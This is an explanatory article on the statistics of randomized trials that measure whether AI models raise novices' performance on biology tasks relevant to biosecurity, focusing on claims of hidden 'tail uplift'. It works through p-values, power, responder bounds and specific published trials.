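# Statistical Objections to Claims of Hidden Tail Uplift in AI Biology Studies

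## What a claim of hidden tail uplift says

Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with what they would otherwise use, usually the internet alone. AI companies and research groups measure it in biology because a language model that helps a student through laboratory work could also help someone who wants to make a biological weapon. Their most direct method is a trial in which some participants have AI and others do not. Often in these trials, AI raises the average result only slightly, or there are too few participants to tell whether it helped.

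Some readers answer that the average is the wrong figure to look at. They argue that a few participants gained a great deal while most gained little or nothing. This is a claim of tail uplift, meaning a gain concentrated in the few best performers, which the average may barely show. An early dispute over how to read such results followed OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, a 2024 study that found modest average gains. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus nonetheless called the study "deeply worrisome".

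### How an uplift trial works

Researchers randomly assign each participant to a group, called an arm. In the simplest design, one arm works with AI plus the internet (the AI arm) and the other with the internet only (the control arm). Both arms attempt the same task, and the researchers score their work. This score is the trial's outcome. The researchers then subtract the control arm's average score from the AI arm's. Random assignment makes this comparison meaningful because the arms can then differ in talent or patience only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck tends to produce.

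The outcome can be a piece of writing or a physical result. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes written trials in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models scored much higher than the control group, so a weak average effect is common in this field but not universal. Laboratory trials are rarer. Anthropic ran a pilot in 2024 and saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well with or without AI, and eight participants were too few to show much either way.

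*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such trials, limits the conclusion of even a well-run trial to the effect of a given AI system on the people studied during the study period. Claims about other people, other tasks or later models need separate evidence.

### Equal averages, unequal top scores

Suppose twenty people take a test marked out of 100, ten in each arm. The scores here are invented.

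| Arm | Scores, lowest to highest | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 38, 41, 44, 46, 49, 51, 53, 56, 59, 63 | 50.0 |
| AI plus internet | 36, 39, 41, 43, 46, 48, 50, 52, 77, 84 | 51.6 |

The averages differ by 1.6 points, but the two best scores, 77 and 84, both come from the AI arm and beat the best control score by 14 and 21 points. The averages are close because the other eight people in the AI arm did slightly worse than their counterparts in the control arm. Anyone looking for tail uplift would focus on the two standouts, meaning people whose scores lie this far above the rest of their arm.

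Now suppose that AI made no difference to anybody, and that two of the twenty participants are very good at the test and would have scored 77 and 84 in either arm. Random assignment puts the better of them in the AI arm half the time. Nine of the remaining nineteen places are then in that arm, so the chance that both people land there is 1/2 × 9/19, or about 24%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of a laboratory trial with few complete successes in either arm, similarly warns that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result".

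That 24% is a p-value. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability that the chosen measure would come out at least as large as it did if every assumption behind the calculation were true. Here the measure is how many of the top two scorers are in the AI arm, and one of the assumptions is that AI has no effect. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when its p-value is 0.05 or lower. The calculation assumes that only luck was at work, so a p-value cannot be the probability that luck explains the result, though people often misread it that way. The assumptions also cover how the analyst behaved, so the 24% is not a valid p-value if someone noticed the 77 and the 84 before deciding to count the top two.

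A 95% confidence interval contains the effect sizes that fit the data tolerably well, meaning that a test of each would give a p-value above 0.05. For the average difference in the invented trial, the standard calculation gives an interval from about −11 to +14 points. The data are therefore compatible with AI lowering scores by ten points on average, having no effect, or raising them by more than ten. If researchers calculated such intervals in very many valid trials, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true effect, but this is not the chance that this particular interval does. In a trial this small, two nearly equal averages are weak evidence that AI does little. Greenland and colleagues warn that even large effects can be "drowned in noise" when a study is small.

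Power is the probability, calculated before a trial begins, that the trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts the power below 20% for a trial with 30 people per arm and a true average gain of 0.4 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of a score from the average). The power is actually closer to a third at the customary significance cut-off of 0.05, and about a tenth at the stricter cut-off of 0.005, which the same document recommends for new claims. On any of these figures, the trial would probably miss the effect. When an underpowered trial does produce a significant result, it also tends to overstate the size of the effect, because only the larger estimates reach significance.

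A trial's statistical power depends on the effect it is meant to detect. A trial may have good power to detect a modest gain shared by everyone but very little to detect a large gain in one person out of twenty, so a report that gives power only for the average effect leaves open whether the trial could have detected a gain in the tail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommends that developers make clear what an uplift experiment does and does not have the power to show.

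### Three claims that people run together

A claim that a trial hides tail uplift may mean that the best scores in the AI arm are higher than the best scores in the control arm. It may instead mean that specific, identifiable participants gained a great deal from AI. Or it may be about how much AI would help people the trial did not recruit, such as experts or skilled AI users. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

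Comparing the arms can test whether the AI arm's upper tail is higher. Before they see the results, the researchers need to choose a measure of the tail, such as the share of participants above a fixed score. They also need enough people in each arm that the top of the distribution is more than one or two individuals, and they need to calculate how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one they found. The invented trial has the right form for this test, but it is too small, and its 24% is no basis for a conclusion.

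It is harder to tell whether a particular participant gained. A responder is someone whose own result is better with AI than it would have been without it. To know whether the person who scored 84 is a responder, we would need the score the same person would have earned on the same task, at the same moment, with only the internet. If that score were 50, AI added 34 points. If it were 86, AI lowered the person's score by two. The table would look the same in both cases. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. *Uplift Regression* (2019), a paper on software for estimating who benefits from a treatment, traces the phrase to the statistician Paul Holland. The problem is less severe for averages, because the control arm's average can be used to estimate what the AI arm would have averaged without AI, but there is no such comparison for a single participant.

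Researchers can infer from a real difference in the tails that AI helps at least a certain share of people. If 15% of a large population would score above 70 with AI and 5% would without it, AI must lift at least 10% of that population above 70. The difference doesn't show who those people are, or whether they rose from 30 or from 69. Identical score distributions in the two arms also don't prove that AI helps no one, because it could help some people and mislead others in ways that leave the distributions the same.

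To find responders, researchers have to test the same people more than once, with and without AI, on tasks of similar difficulty and in random order. The results are still approximate, because what participants learn on the first task can affect how they do on the second. Researchers may also learn from chat logs that a participant got a crucial step from the AI, but not whether the participant would otherwise have found it on a website an hour later.

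Claims about experts and skilled AI users depend on whom the researchers recruited, so further analysis of novices' scores can't settle them. There are still reasons to take them seriously. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, points out that a trial measures a combination of what the model can do at its best and how well the participants can get it to do that. The participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) were 57 biology novices, 47 of whom had a technical background. The AI working alone often outscored the novices who were using it. Those novices evidently left some of its ability unused, and more skilled users might use more of it.

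*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that its laboratory trial may understate what more proficient novices could achieve. It also reports that heavier use of AI did not predict success on the one task where this could be checked, though heavy use is not the same as skilled use. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of the trial's transcripts, found that the mid-2025 models handled poor prompts much less well than 2026 models do. If so, ordinary users may now get some of the benefit that once required skill, and a claim that the trial missed uplift among skilled users becomes partly a claim about newer models it did not test.

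None of this shows how much experts gain, or even that they gain more. Experts can spot a wrong answer and ask a better follow-up question, but they also have less to learn. The evidence would have to come from a randomized trial of experts. METR urges researchers to start piloting such trials now, though it expects them to be considerably harder to run because expert teams are hard to recruit and success on novel research is hard to define.

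### Why the tail matters, and what a skeptic can object

If a single success could cause a catastrophe, the number of people capable of it matters more than people's average ability. If AI raised the share of people able to finish some dangerous project from one in a thousand to three in a thousand, the average would hardly move, but there would be three times as many people to worry about. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who fears that if many malicious people had easy access to the means of mass killing, "sooner or later one of them will do it". The same article gives a reason for doubt. The United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare, so lack of ability cannot be the only thing holding people back. Trials measure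 how well people can do a task, and a high score is not evidence of intent.

A skeptic can raise five statistical objections to a tail claim that rests on a few high scores. These objections apply to all kinds of experiments, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists most of the underlying faults as threats to AI trials. Any of the objections would weaken the evidence for tail uplift, but none would show that AI helped nobody.

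- The sample may be too small for its few best performers to tell us much about anyone else.
- Chance may have put the strongest people in the AI arm, as it easily could have in the invented trial.
- The standouts may owe part of their scores to a good day, in which case regression to the mean would bring them nearer the average when someone measured them again.
- Some of the gap may be grader variance, meaning differences in score that come from who graded the work, or when, and not from its quality.
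- The pattern may come from a post-hoc analysis, one that somebody chose after seeing the results, and a person who looks at enough subgroups and cut-offs will usually find something striking in one of them.

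## Stating the claim so that a small trial could contradict it

A more basic objection than these five is that people often argue for tail uplift in a way that no trial could contradict. If the AI arm does better on average, they count that as uplift. If the averages are equal, they say the uplift is in the tail, hidden by the average. If the AI arm's best scores are unremarkable too, they say the trial was too small to include the people who matter. Someone who reasons this way would reach the same conclusion whatever the participants did, so the trial gives them no evidence.

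*Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 essay on whether open-source AI could help bioterrorists, made a related complaint about work that relied on an experiment with no control group. It accused a major funder of paying for research that is "always going to give the same result". Adding a control group fixes the design, because the AI group can then do worse than the control group. But a reader can still interpret the scores in a way that leads to the same conclusion whatever they are.

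The objection is to how people argue for tail uplift, and they can answer it by saying in advance which results would prove them wrong.

### Naming a share, a gain and an outcome

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* objects to the word "uplift" because it implies that improvement is expected. It recommends describing a trial as estimating the effect of a specific AI system on a specific outcome, in a specific population, compared with a specific alternative. A claim about the tail also needs to state what share of people gain and how much they gain.

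The claim that some novices gain a great deal from AI is compatible with any result. A testable version is that at least 10% of novices would finish this project in eight weeks with mid-2025 AI models but would fail to finish it with the internet alone. If that is true, the completion rate should be at least 10 percentage points higher in the AI arm than in the control arm, unless AI also causes some people to fail. If a large enough trial finds no such gap, this version is wrong.

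Someone can always rescue a failed claim by changing it afterwards, for example by lowering the 10% to 1%, or by changing the outcome from finishing the project to finishing part of it sooner. The revised claim might be true, but the trial that prompted the revision isn't an independent test of it.

### The Active Site trial

In February 2026, the research nonprofit Active Site reported results from what was then the largest laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They gave everyone four hours of training in how to use AI, then randomly assigned 77 participants to an AI arm, with access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to a control arm. The participants worked alone in a laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight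 weeks in the summer of 2025.

The researchers gave participants goals and equipment but no instructions, and let them attempt each of the five tasks as often as they liked. The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the participants started, was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. Together these three tasks stand in for the main steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

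Four of the 77 people in the AI arm completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the control arm (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had estimated from pilot work how many people would succeed, and their estimates were far too high for two of the three core tasks.

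| Task | Planned, internet only | Planned, AI plus internet | Actual, internet only | Actual, AI plus internet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |
| All three | 18.8% | 40.4% | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With about 75 people per arm, the trial would have had 90% power if the true completion rates had been 18.8% and 40.4%. Hong and colleagues recalculated the power using the control arm's actual completion rate of 6.6%. They found that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an increase to about 12% (an odds ratio of 2) and a 73% chance of detecting an increase to about 17% (an odds ratio of 3).

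Statisticians often distrust power calculations made after a trial, because a calculation based on the observed effect only restates the p-value. Hong and colleagues instead used hypothetical effects and took only the control arm's completion rate from the data, so their figures do show how limited the trial's power was.

### Signs of a modest benefit

Some of the other outcomes look better for AI. The AI arm had the higher success rate on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant when the researchers counted everyone they had randomized. Cell culture came closest (p = 0.059), and the AI arm also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks after the warm-up into 22 steps, and on 21 of them, a larger share of the AI arm than of the other arm completed the step. (Active Site reports 16 of 17 in its own summary.)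 The researchers' statistical model gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

The 22 results are not independent, so the AI arm's lead in 21 of them is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also completed the first four, so a lead at the beginning carries over to later steps. The same people also attempted all the tasks, so if chance had put a few more patient or careful people in the AI arm, they could have raised nearly every count.

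Because so few people finished the core sequence, Hong and colleagues decided after seeing the results to also fit a model that pooled the five tasks. They estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range under the model. (The simple risk ratio has the same upper limit by coincidence.) The estimated probability that AI helps on such a task is about 85%.

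For the core sequence, the pooled estimate is 1.32, even though fewer people in the AI arm completed it. The statistical model produces this estimate by borrowing information from tasks on which more people succeeded and the AI arm did better. That is sensible if AI helps to a similar degree across tasks. Molecular cloning gives some reason to doubt this, because the AI models often recommended the wrong materials for it, and Rodriguez and colleagues later found that wrong advice was frequent. Completing the sequence requires success at every task, so it is at least as hard as the hardest task.

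The best reading of the trial is that mid-2025 AI probably gave novices modest help but didn't transform what they could do. The trial provides much less evidence on whether a few of them gained a great deal.

### A prediction that could fail, and did

Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% of the control arm and 27% of the AI arm would complete the core sequence.

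The forecast for the AI arm was badly wrong. If 27% of such novices could finish with AI, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would be about one in a million. The superforecasters did better, with median forecasts of 8% and 16%, but even a true rate of 16% would produce so few successes only about 0.4% of the time. The virologists expected 30% and 40%. The overall forecast of 12% for the control arm could still be right, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes among 76 people about 9% of the time.

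The forecast was close to a claim about the tail, although nobody framed it this way. Only about one participant in seventeen completed the core sequence, so finishing it was already exceptional. Forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it imply that AI would help roughly 15 more in every 100 novices finish. The confidence interval for the actual difference runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points, which excludes a gain of 15.

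The respondents also said in advance how different results would affect their estimates of biological risk. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability that people would accidentally or deliberately cause a major disease outbreak in 2028. Of the 65 respondents who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. In the same follow-up, the median rose to 0.7% when they considered a hypothetical repeat in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm finished. Trial results could therefore raise or lower these respondents' estimates, as the falsifiability objection requires.

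METR likewise found it very useful to have predictions on record. It also says the trial settled a dispute about how well novices do without AI, which would make a gain of 15 percentage points in a later trial easier to interpret. But some numerical forecasts are hard to test. The respondents' median forecast for the AI arm of a 2026 repeat was 7%, rising to 11% by 2030. With 77 people, those rates would mean about five and eight successes, a difference that chance could easily produce or erase.

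### Why a limit on the average does not protect against a small group

Hong and colleagues conclude from their pooled analysis that average effects above 2.6-fold are unlikely. That limit on the average doesn't rule out much larger gains for some individuals.

If AI helps some people and makes no difference to the rest, the average gain is the share of people it helps multiplied by their average gain. For example, suppose AI raises the chance of finishing the core sequence from the usual 6.6% to 100% for 1% of novices. That multiplies their chances by 15, but the overall completion rate rises only from 6.6% to about 7.5%, a risk ratio of 1.14.

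The trial's results are compatible with an average gain of up to 6.9 percentage points, so they contradict a claim if the same multiplication gives a larger average gain.

| Claim about the core sequence | Average gain it implies | Within the trial's interval? |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of novices gain 50 points | 10.0 points | No |
| 10% of novices become certain to finish | 9.3 points | No |
| 5% of novices become certain to finish | 4.7 points | Yes |
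| 1% of novices become certain to finish | 0.9 points | Yes |

An upper limit on the average gain therefore constrains claims about fairly large groups. If a fifth of novices gained and nobody lost, the average gain among that fifth could be at most about 35 points. For a group smaller than about 7% of novices, the trial sets no useful limit, because the data would fit even if everyone in the group were certain to succeed.

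A defender of the second claim in the table could reply that AI also caused other novices to fail, and that these losses canceled the gains. This is possible, but it is a further claim, and the defender would need to state what share of novices AI harmed and by how much, and give evidence. Hong and colleagues looked for subgroups that AI affected differently and found none, though they could check this only for cell culture.

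### When the sample may contain no responders

A small trial may not include a single person of the kind the claim describes. If 1% of people are responders, the chance that none of 77 participants is a responder is 0.99^77, or 46%. The chance of exactly one is 36%. That person might raise the number of completions in the AI arm from four to five, and nobody could tell from the results that a responder had taken part.

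Researchers can also use this calculation in reverse to estimate how common something could be if they never saw it. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance that nobody in a sample of *n* people succeeds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives an upper limit of roughly 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. After zero successes among 77 people, the true rate could still be almost 4%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 300 people without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000.

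The rule works only for events that researchers can observe and count, such as finishing a project within a week. Researchers can't count responders directly, so they have to compare the rate of a rare success between the two arms, which takes many more participants.

For a comparison of two rates, *p*₀ in the control arm and *p*₁ in the AI arm, a standard approximation for the number of people needed in each arm is

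*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)².

The 7.85 corresponds to 80% power and the usual two-sided significance threshold of 0.05. To detect an increase from 1% to 3%, a trial needs about 765 people per arm, ten times as many as Active Site had. On average, about eight people would succeed in the control arm and 23 in the AI arm. Detecting an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% takes about 7,800 people per arm. When AI triples a rare success rate, the number needed per arm is roughly eight divided by the original rate, so the trial must be ten times larger if success is ten times rarer.

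The falsifiability objection tends to confuse a claim that lacks support with one that can't be tested. A claim that AI raises some success rate from 1% to 3% is testable, since a trial with 1,530 people would probably detect the increase. A trial with 153 people is too small to do so. Critics can fairly say that the smaller trial doesn't support the claim, but not that the claim is unfalsifiable.

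### Ten people at Los Alamos

An even smaller trial shows how little a comparison can rule out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, none of whom had worked in a biology laboratory. Five used OpenAI's ChatGPT o1 and the internet for a three-day task with bacteria, and five used only the internet. Each participant had up to two attempts, and a specialist helped those who got stuck.

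Each arm had five people. On the first attempt, three people in the AI arm and one in the control arm finished. After two attempts, the totals were four and three. A chemical test of the final samples confirmed success for three people in the AI arm and two in the control arm. If AI made no difference, the AI arm would still have a lead at least as large as three to one about 26% of the time, and one at least as large as four to three half the time. With arms this small, a one-sided test reaches significance only if the arms differ by at least four successes, such as five to one.

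Romero-Severson and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot lacked statistical power, and describe the results as consistent with uplift. The results are just as consistent with AI having no effect, and almost any result would have been consistent with uplift. Even if AI doubled the true success rate from 40% to 80%, the AI arm would do no better than the control arm about one time in seven. If rare responders make up 1% of people, a group of five will include none of them 95% of the time.

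The Los Alamos team argues that formal hypothesis testing makes little sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcome is too hard to measure. Instead of relying mainly on larger samples, it would keep a detailed record of where participants go wrong and how they use the AI. Getting such a record is a good reason to run a pilot. For example, the team noticed that an earlier version of the AI kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Observations like this can suggest how AI helps or hinders someone, but they can't establish a claim about the tail, which is about how many people AI helps.

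The team suggests, as a rule of thumb, that about 100 people in the AI arm might be a reasonable start for detecting uplift that occurs 1% of the time. That is too few to be confident of seeing even one case, because a sample of 100 will include none 37% of the time. By the rule of three, reducing that chance to 5% takes about 300 people.

### How many people could AI have helped?

Even a trial with unlimited participants would not reveal exactly how many of them were responders. It would, however, put limits on the number. If we set luck aside and treat each person's result with and without AI as fixed, everyone falls into one of four groups:

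- people who would finish either way (share *a*)
- people who would finish only with AI (share *b*)
- people who would finish only without AI (share *c*)
- people who would not finish either way (share *d*)

The responders are share *b*. The completion rate in the AI arm, *p*₁, is *a* + *b*, and the rate in the control arm, *p*₀, is *a* + *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives *b* = *p*₁ − *p*₀ + *c*. Since *c* can't be negative, *b* is at least *p*₁ − *p*₀, and it can't be below zero either. The upper limit follows from the fact that every responder finishes with AI, so *b* can't exceed *p*₁, and fails without it, so *b* can't exceed 1 − *p*₀. Putting these together:

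max(0, *p*₁ − *p*₀) ≤ *b* ≤ min(*p*₁, 1 − *p*₀).

*High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) traces such limits to the mathematicians George Boole, in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet, in 1935. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), which uses the corresponding formula for the share of people a treatment harms, explains that randomization can't narrow the range because each participant is in only one arm. Researchers can narrow it only by adding assumptions, and *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) describes the assumptions needed to get a single figure as strong and untestable.

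For the core sequence in the Active Site trial, *p*₁ is 5.2% and *p*₀ is 6.6%. If those were the exact rates for all such novices, the share who finished because of AI would lie between 0 and 5.2%. It would reach 5.2% only in the odd case where everyone who finished with AI would have failed without it, and everyone who could finish without AI would have failed with it. If AI never causes anyone to fail, the best estimate of the share it helped is zero, because the AI arm's completion rate was no higher than the other arm's.

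This range ignores sampling error. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 13%, so the range's upper limit could be as high as 13%.

For cell culture, with success rates of 69% and 55%, the same formula puts the share AI helped between 14% and 45%. Here the lower limit is above zero, so if the observed rates were exact, AI must have made the difference for at least one novice in seven. But they are estimates, and the confidence interval for the gap between them just includes zero. Still, the trial's best evidence of responders comes from this task, which most participants managed, rather than from the few people who completed every task.

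The range narrows as the task gets harder for people without AI. If nobody could finish without AI, *p*₀ would be zero, both limits would equal *p*₁, and everyone who succeeded in the AI arm would be a responder. This is one good reason to use tasks that few or no people in the control arm can complete, as Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend. They warn that finding such a task takes a great deal of trial and error.

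### The skeptic has to name a number too

A small trial's weakness also limits what a skeptic can conclude from it. In a commentary on OpenAI's 2024 study, which had about 25 people in each of four groups, Marcus pointed out that researchers can't prove a null hypothesis, the assumption that AI has no effect, and can only reject it when the data are clear enough. If a small trial finds no tail uplift, a reader can't conclude that none exists, because the trial could not test that claim.

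Skeptics can avoid this mistake the same way their opponents can, by saying how large an effect they deny. The Active Site trial is good evidence against the claim that mid-2025 AI made an extra 10% of novices certain to complete the core sequence. Assuming a true completion rate of 6.6% without AI, four successes among 77 people are about 60 times more likely if AI made no difference than if that claim were true. For a claim of 1% instead of 10%, the same result is only about 1.2 times more likely if AI made no difference. Someone who initially thought no difference and the 1% claim equally likely should now be about 55% confident that AI made no difference.

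## Checking whether the top scores exceed what chance produces

Someone in a study will always have the highest score. If that person had AI and scored far above everyone else, then before crediting the AI we need to know how high the best score in an arm usually is when AI has no effect.

### How high the best score gets by luck

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) and AI has no effect. The best of 25 people will then score, on average, about 2 standard deviations above the mean. By chance, 95% of the time, the best score will be between 1.1 and 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Larger arms tend to produce higher best scores.

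| People in the arm | Expected best score, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance that somebody is at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 6% |
| 25 | 1.97 | 14% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 27% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 46% |

If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one person in 160 scores at least 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. An arm of 100 people will still include at least one such score almost half the time. If real scores have more extreme values than a normal distribution, such high scores are even more common.

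The gap between the top scorer and the rest of the AI arm is poor evidence that AI helped, because the control arm has a top scorer too. A claim of tail uplift requires the top of the AI arm to be higher than the top of the control arm. Comparing only the two best scores is not enough, because with 25 people per arm and no AI effect, the best AI score will beat the best control score by at least one standard deviation about one time in twelve, and the reverse is just as likely.

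In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon researchers and outside specialists had 527 non-experts write plans for hypothetical attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In biology, specialists rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as expert-level or better, which exceeded the study's threshold of 10%. But the researchers applied this measure only to plans written with AI, so the 19% could be a large increase over what people achieve with the internet alone, or no increase. The study compared the two groups only on averages, and on those it found no material uplift in biology.

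Arm size also affects the top score. For plans written from scratch, the biology comparison had 90 people without AI and 49 with it. If AI had no effect, the best of 90 normally distributed scores would be about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the best of 49 because the group is larger. Comparing the share of each arm above a fixed score avoids this problem.

### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

In January 2024, OpenAI published the study that Marcus found so worrying. It tested GPT-4, which is long out of date, but the argument over the results covers most of the ways people try to infer a tail effect from a small trial.

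OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. It randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. The experts used a research version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, and the students used the standard version. In a supervised session of up to five hours, everyone attempted five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release.

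Graders who did not know which participants had used AI scored each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and asked participants how difficult they found it.

On average, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 points for students. It raised completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. Innovation scores were low in every group, and GPT-4 saved no time. After OpenAI corrected for the number of tests it had run, none of the differences was statistically significant. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy.

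OpenAI also ran an analysis closer to a test for tail uplift. In principle, only a score of 10 meant that a participant had completed a task, but OpenAI treated 8 or above as a reason for concern. It counted how many people in each group reached that level on each task, and compared the counts using Barnard's exact test, which suits small numbers. It also compared the groups on how many of the five tasks each participant had completed at that level.

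OpenAI considered thresholds from 7 to 10. At 9 and 10, too few people qualified for useful comparisons on any task except ideation. At 7 and 8, experts with GPT-4 reached the threshold more often than experts without it. These differences weren't statistically significant for single tasks or for the totals, though OpenAI described the effect on the totals as moderately large.

### Did the correction hide a real gain?

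When AI has no effect, a single test with the usual cut-off of 0.05 has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With ten independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% but makes real effects harder to detect.

OpenAI tested five outcomes on five tasks in two cohorts, for a total of 50 comparisons. Correcting for all 50 would lower the significance cut-off from 0.05 to 0.001. With 25 people per arm, the smallest average gain a test has an 80% chance of detecting would rise from about 0.7 standard deviations to about 1.2. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects.

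OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy and so made no correction. Marcus drew on this to argue that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies in which a scientist tries many unrelated comparisons and reports whichever one works. In his view, OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 makes people more accurate, so it should have run one test without a correction. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described the correction as the core objection to the study.

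Marcus has a strong case on the average effect. Each person's five accuracy scores all measure how well that person did, so combining them gives a less noisy measure. Testing each task separately loses that advantage, and the Bonferroni correction makes a real effect even harder to detect. The correction is also stricter than necessary when outcomes are correlated, as scores from the same people usually are.

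But his argument holds only if total accuracy was the main outcome from the start. OpenAI reported five outcomes for two cohorts, and picking one because it turned out well brings back the original problem. Even if total accuracy was the obvious choice, testing it separately in experts and students makes two tests, which would put the corrected cut-off at 0.025.

The footnote also gives no p-value and doesn't specify a cohort. It is very unlikely to refer to the students alone, because a gain of 0.25 points with 25 people per arm would be significant only if their average scores had a standard deviation of about half a point, which is very small on a ten-point scale. It more likely refers to the experts or to both cohorts together. OpenAI also used one-sided tests, which check only for improvement, so a result that was barely significant would have failed an ordinary two-sided test.

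OpenAI's own conclusion that GPT-4 provides "at most" a mild uplift is a claim about the largest effect GPT-4 could have had, which a non-significant result doesn't establish. If the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, for example, the 95% confidence interval for their gain would run from about 0 to 1.7 points. For cases like this, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a limit the researchers set in advance.

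Researchers still disagree about the correction. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the Bonferroni method can hide real risks, and want uplift studies to report p-values both with and without it. Gupta and colleagues kept the correction in their 2026 study and also required an average gain of at least 10% of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 10, that is 0.9 points, so the OpenAI experts' gain of 0.88 would have narrowly missed it.

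The choice matters less when effects are large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, access to newer models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio was 2.63 to 6.87, so the result would easily remain significant after a correction for 50 tests.

Even if the argument about the correction is right, it does not establish tail uplift. An average gain of 0.88 points could occur because every expert gained a little under one point, or because three of the 25 gained about seven points each and the other 22 gained nothing. The test of total accuracy cannot distinguish between the two cases.

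### Five tasks out of five

Marcus next pointed out that on all five tasks, more experts scored at least 8 with GPT-4 than without it. He compared this to flipping five coins and getting the same specified side every time, which has a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. He wrote that the result is significant "even by that crude measure".

Unlike coin flips, the results on the five tasks were not independent, because the same 50 experts attempted all five. A few more capable people in the AI arm could have produced a lead on every task, as with the 22 steps in the Active Site trial.

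How much this matters depends on how strongly people's scores on different tasks are correlated. Suppose AI has no effect and the differences between the arms are roughly normal. With a correlation of 0.25 between any two tasks, the AI arm would lead on all five about 9% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, that rises to about 17%, more than five times Marcus's 3%.

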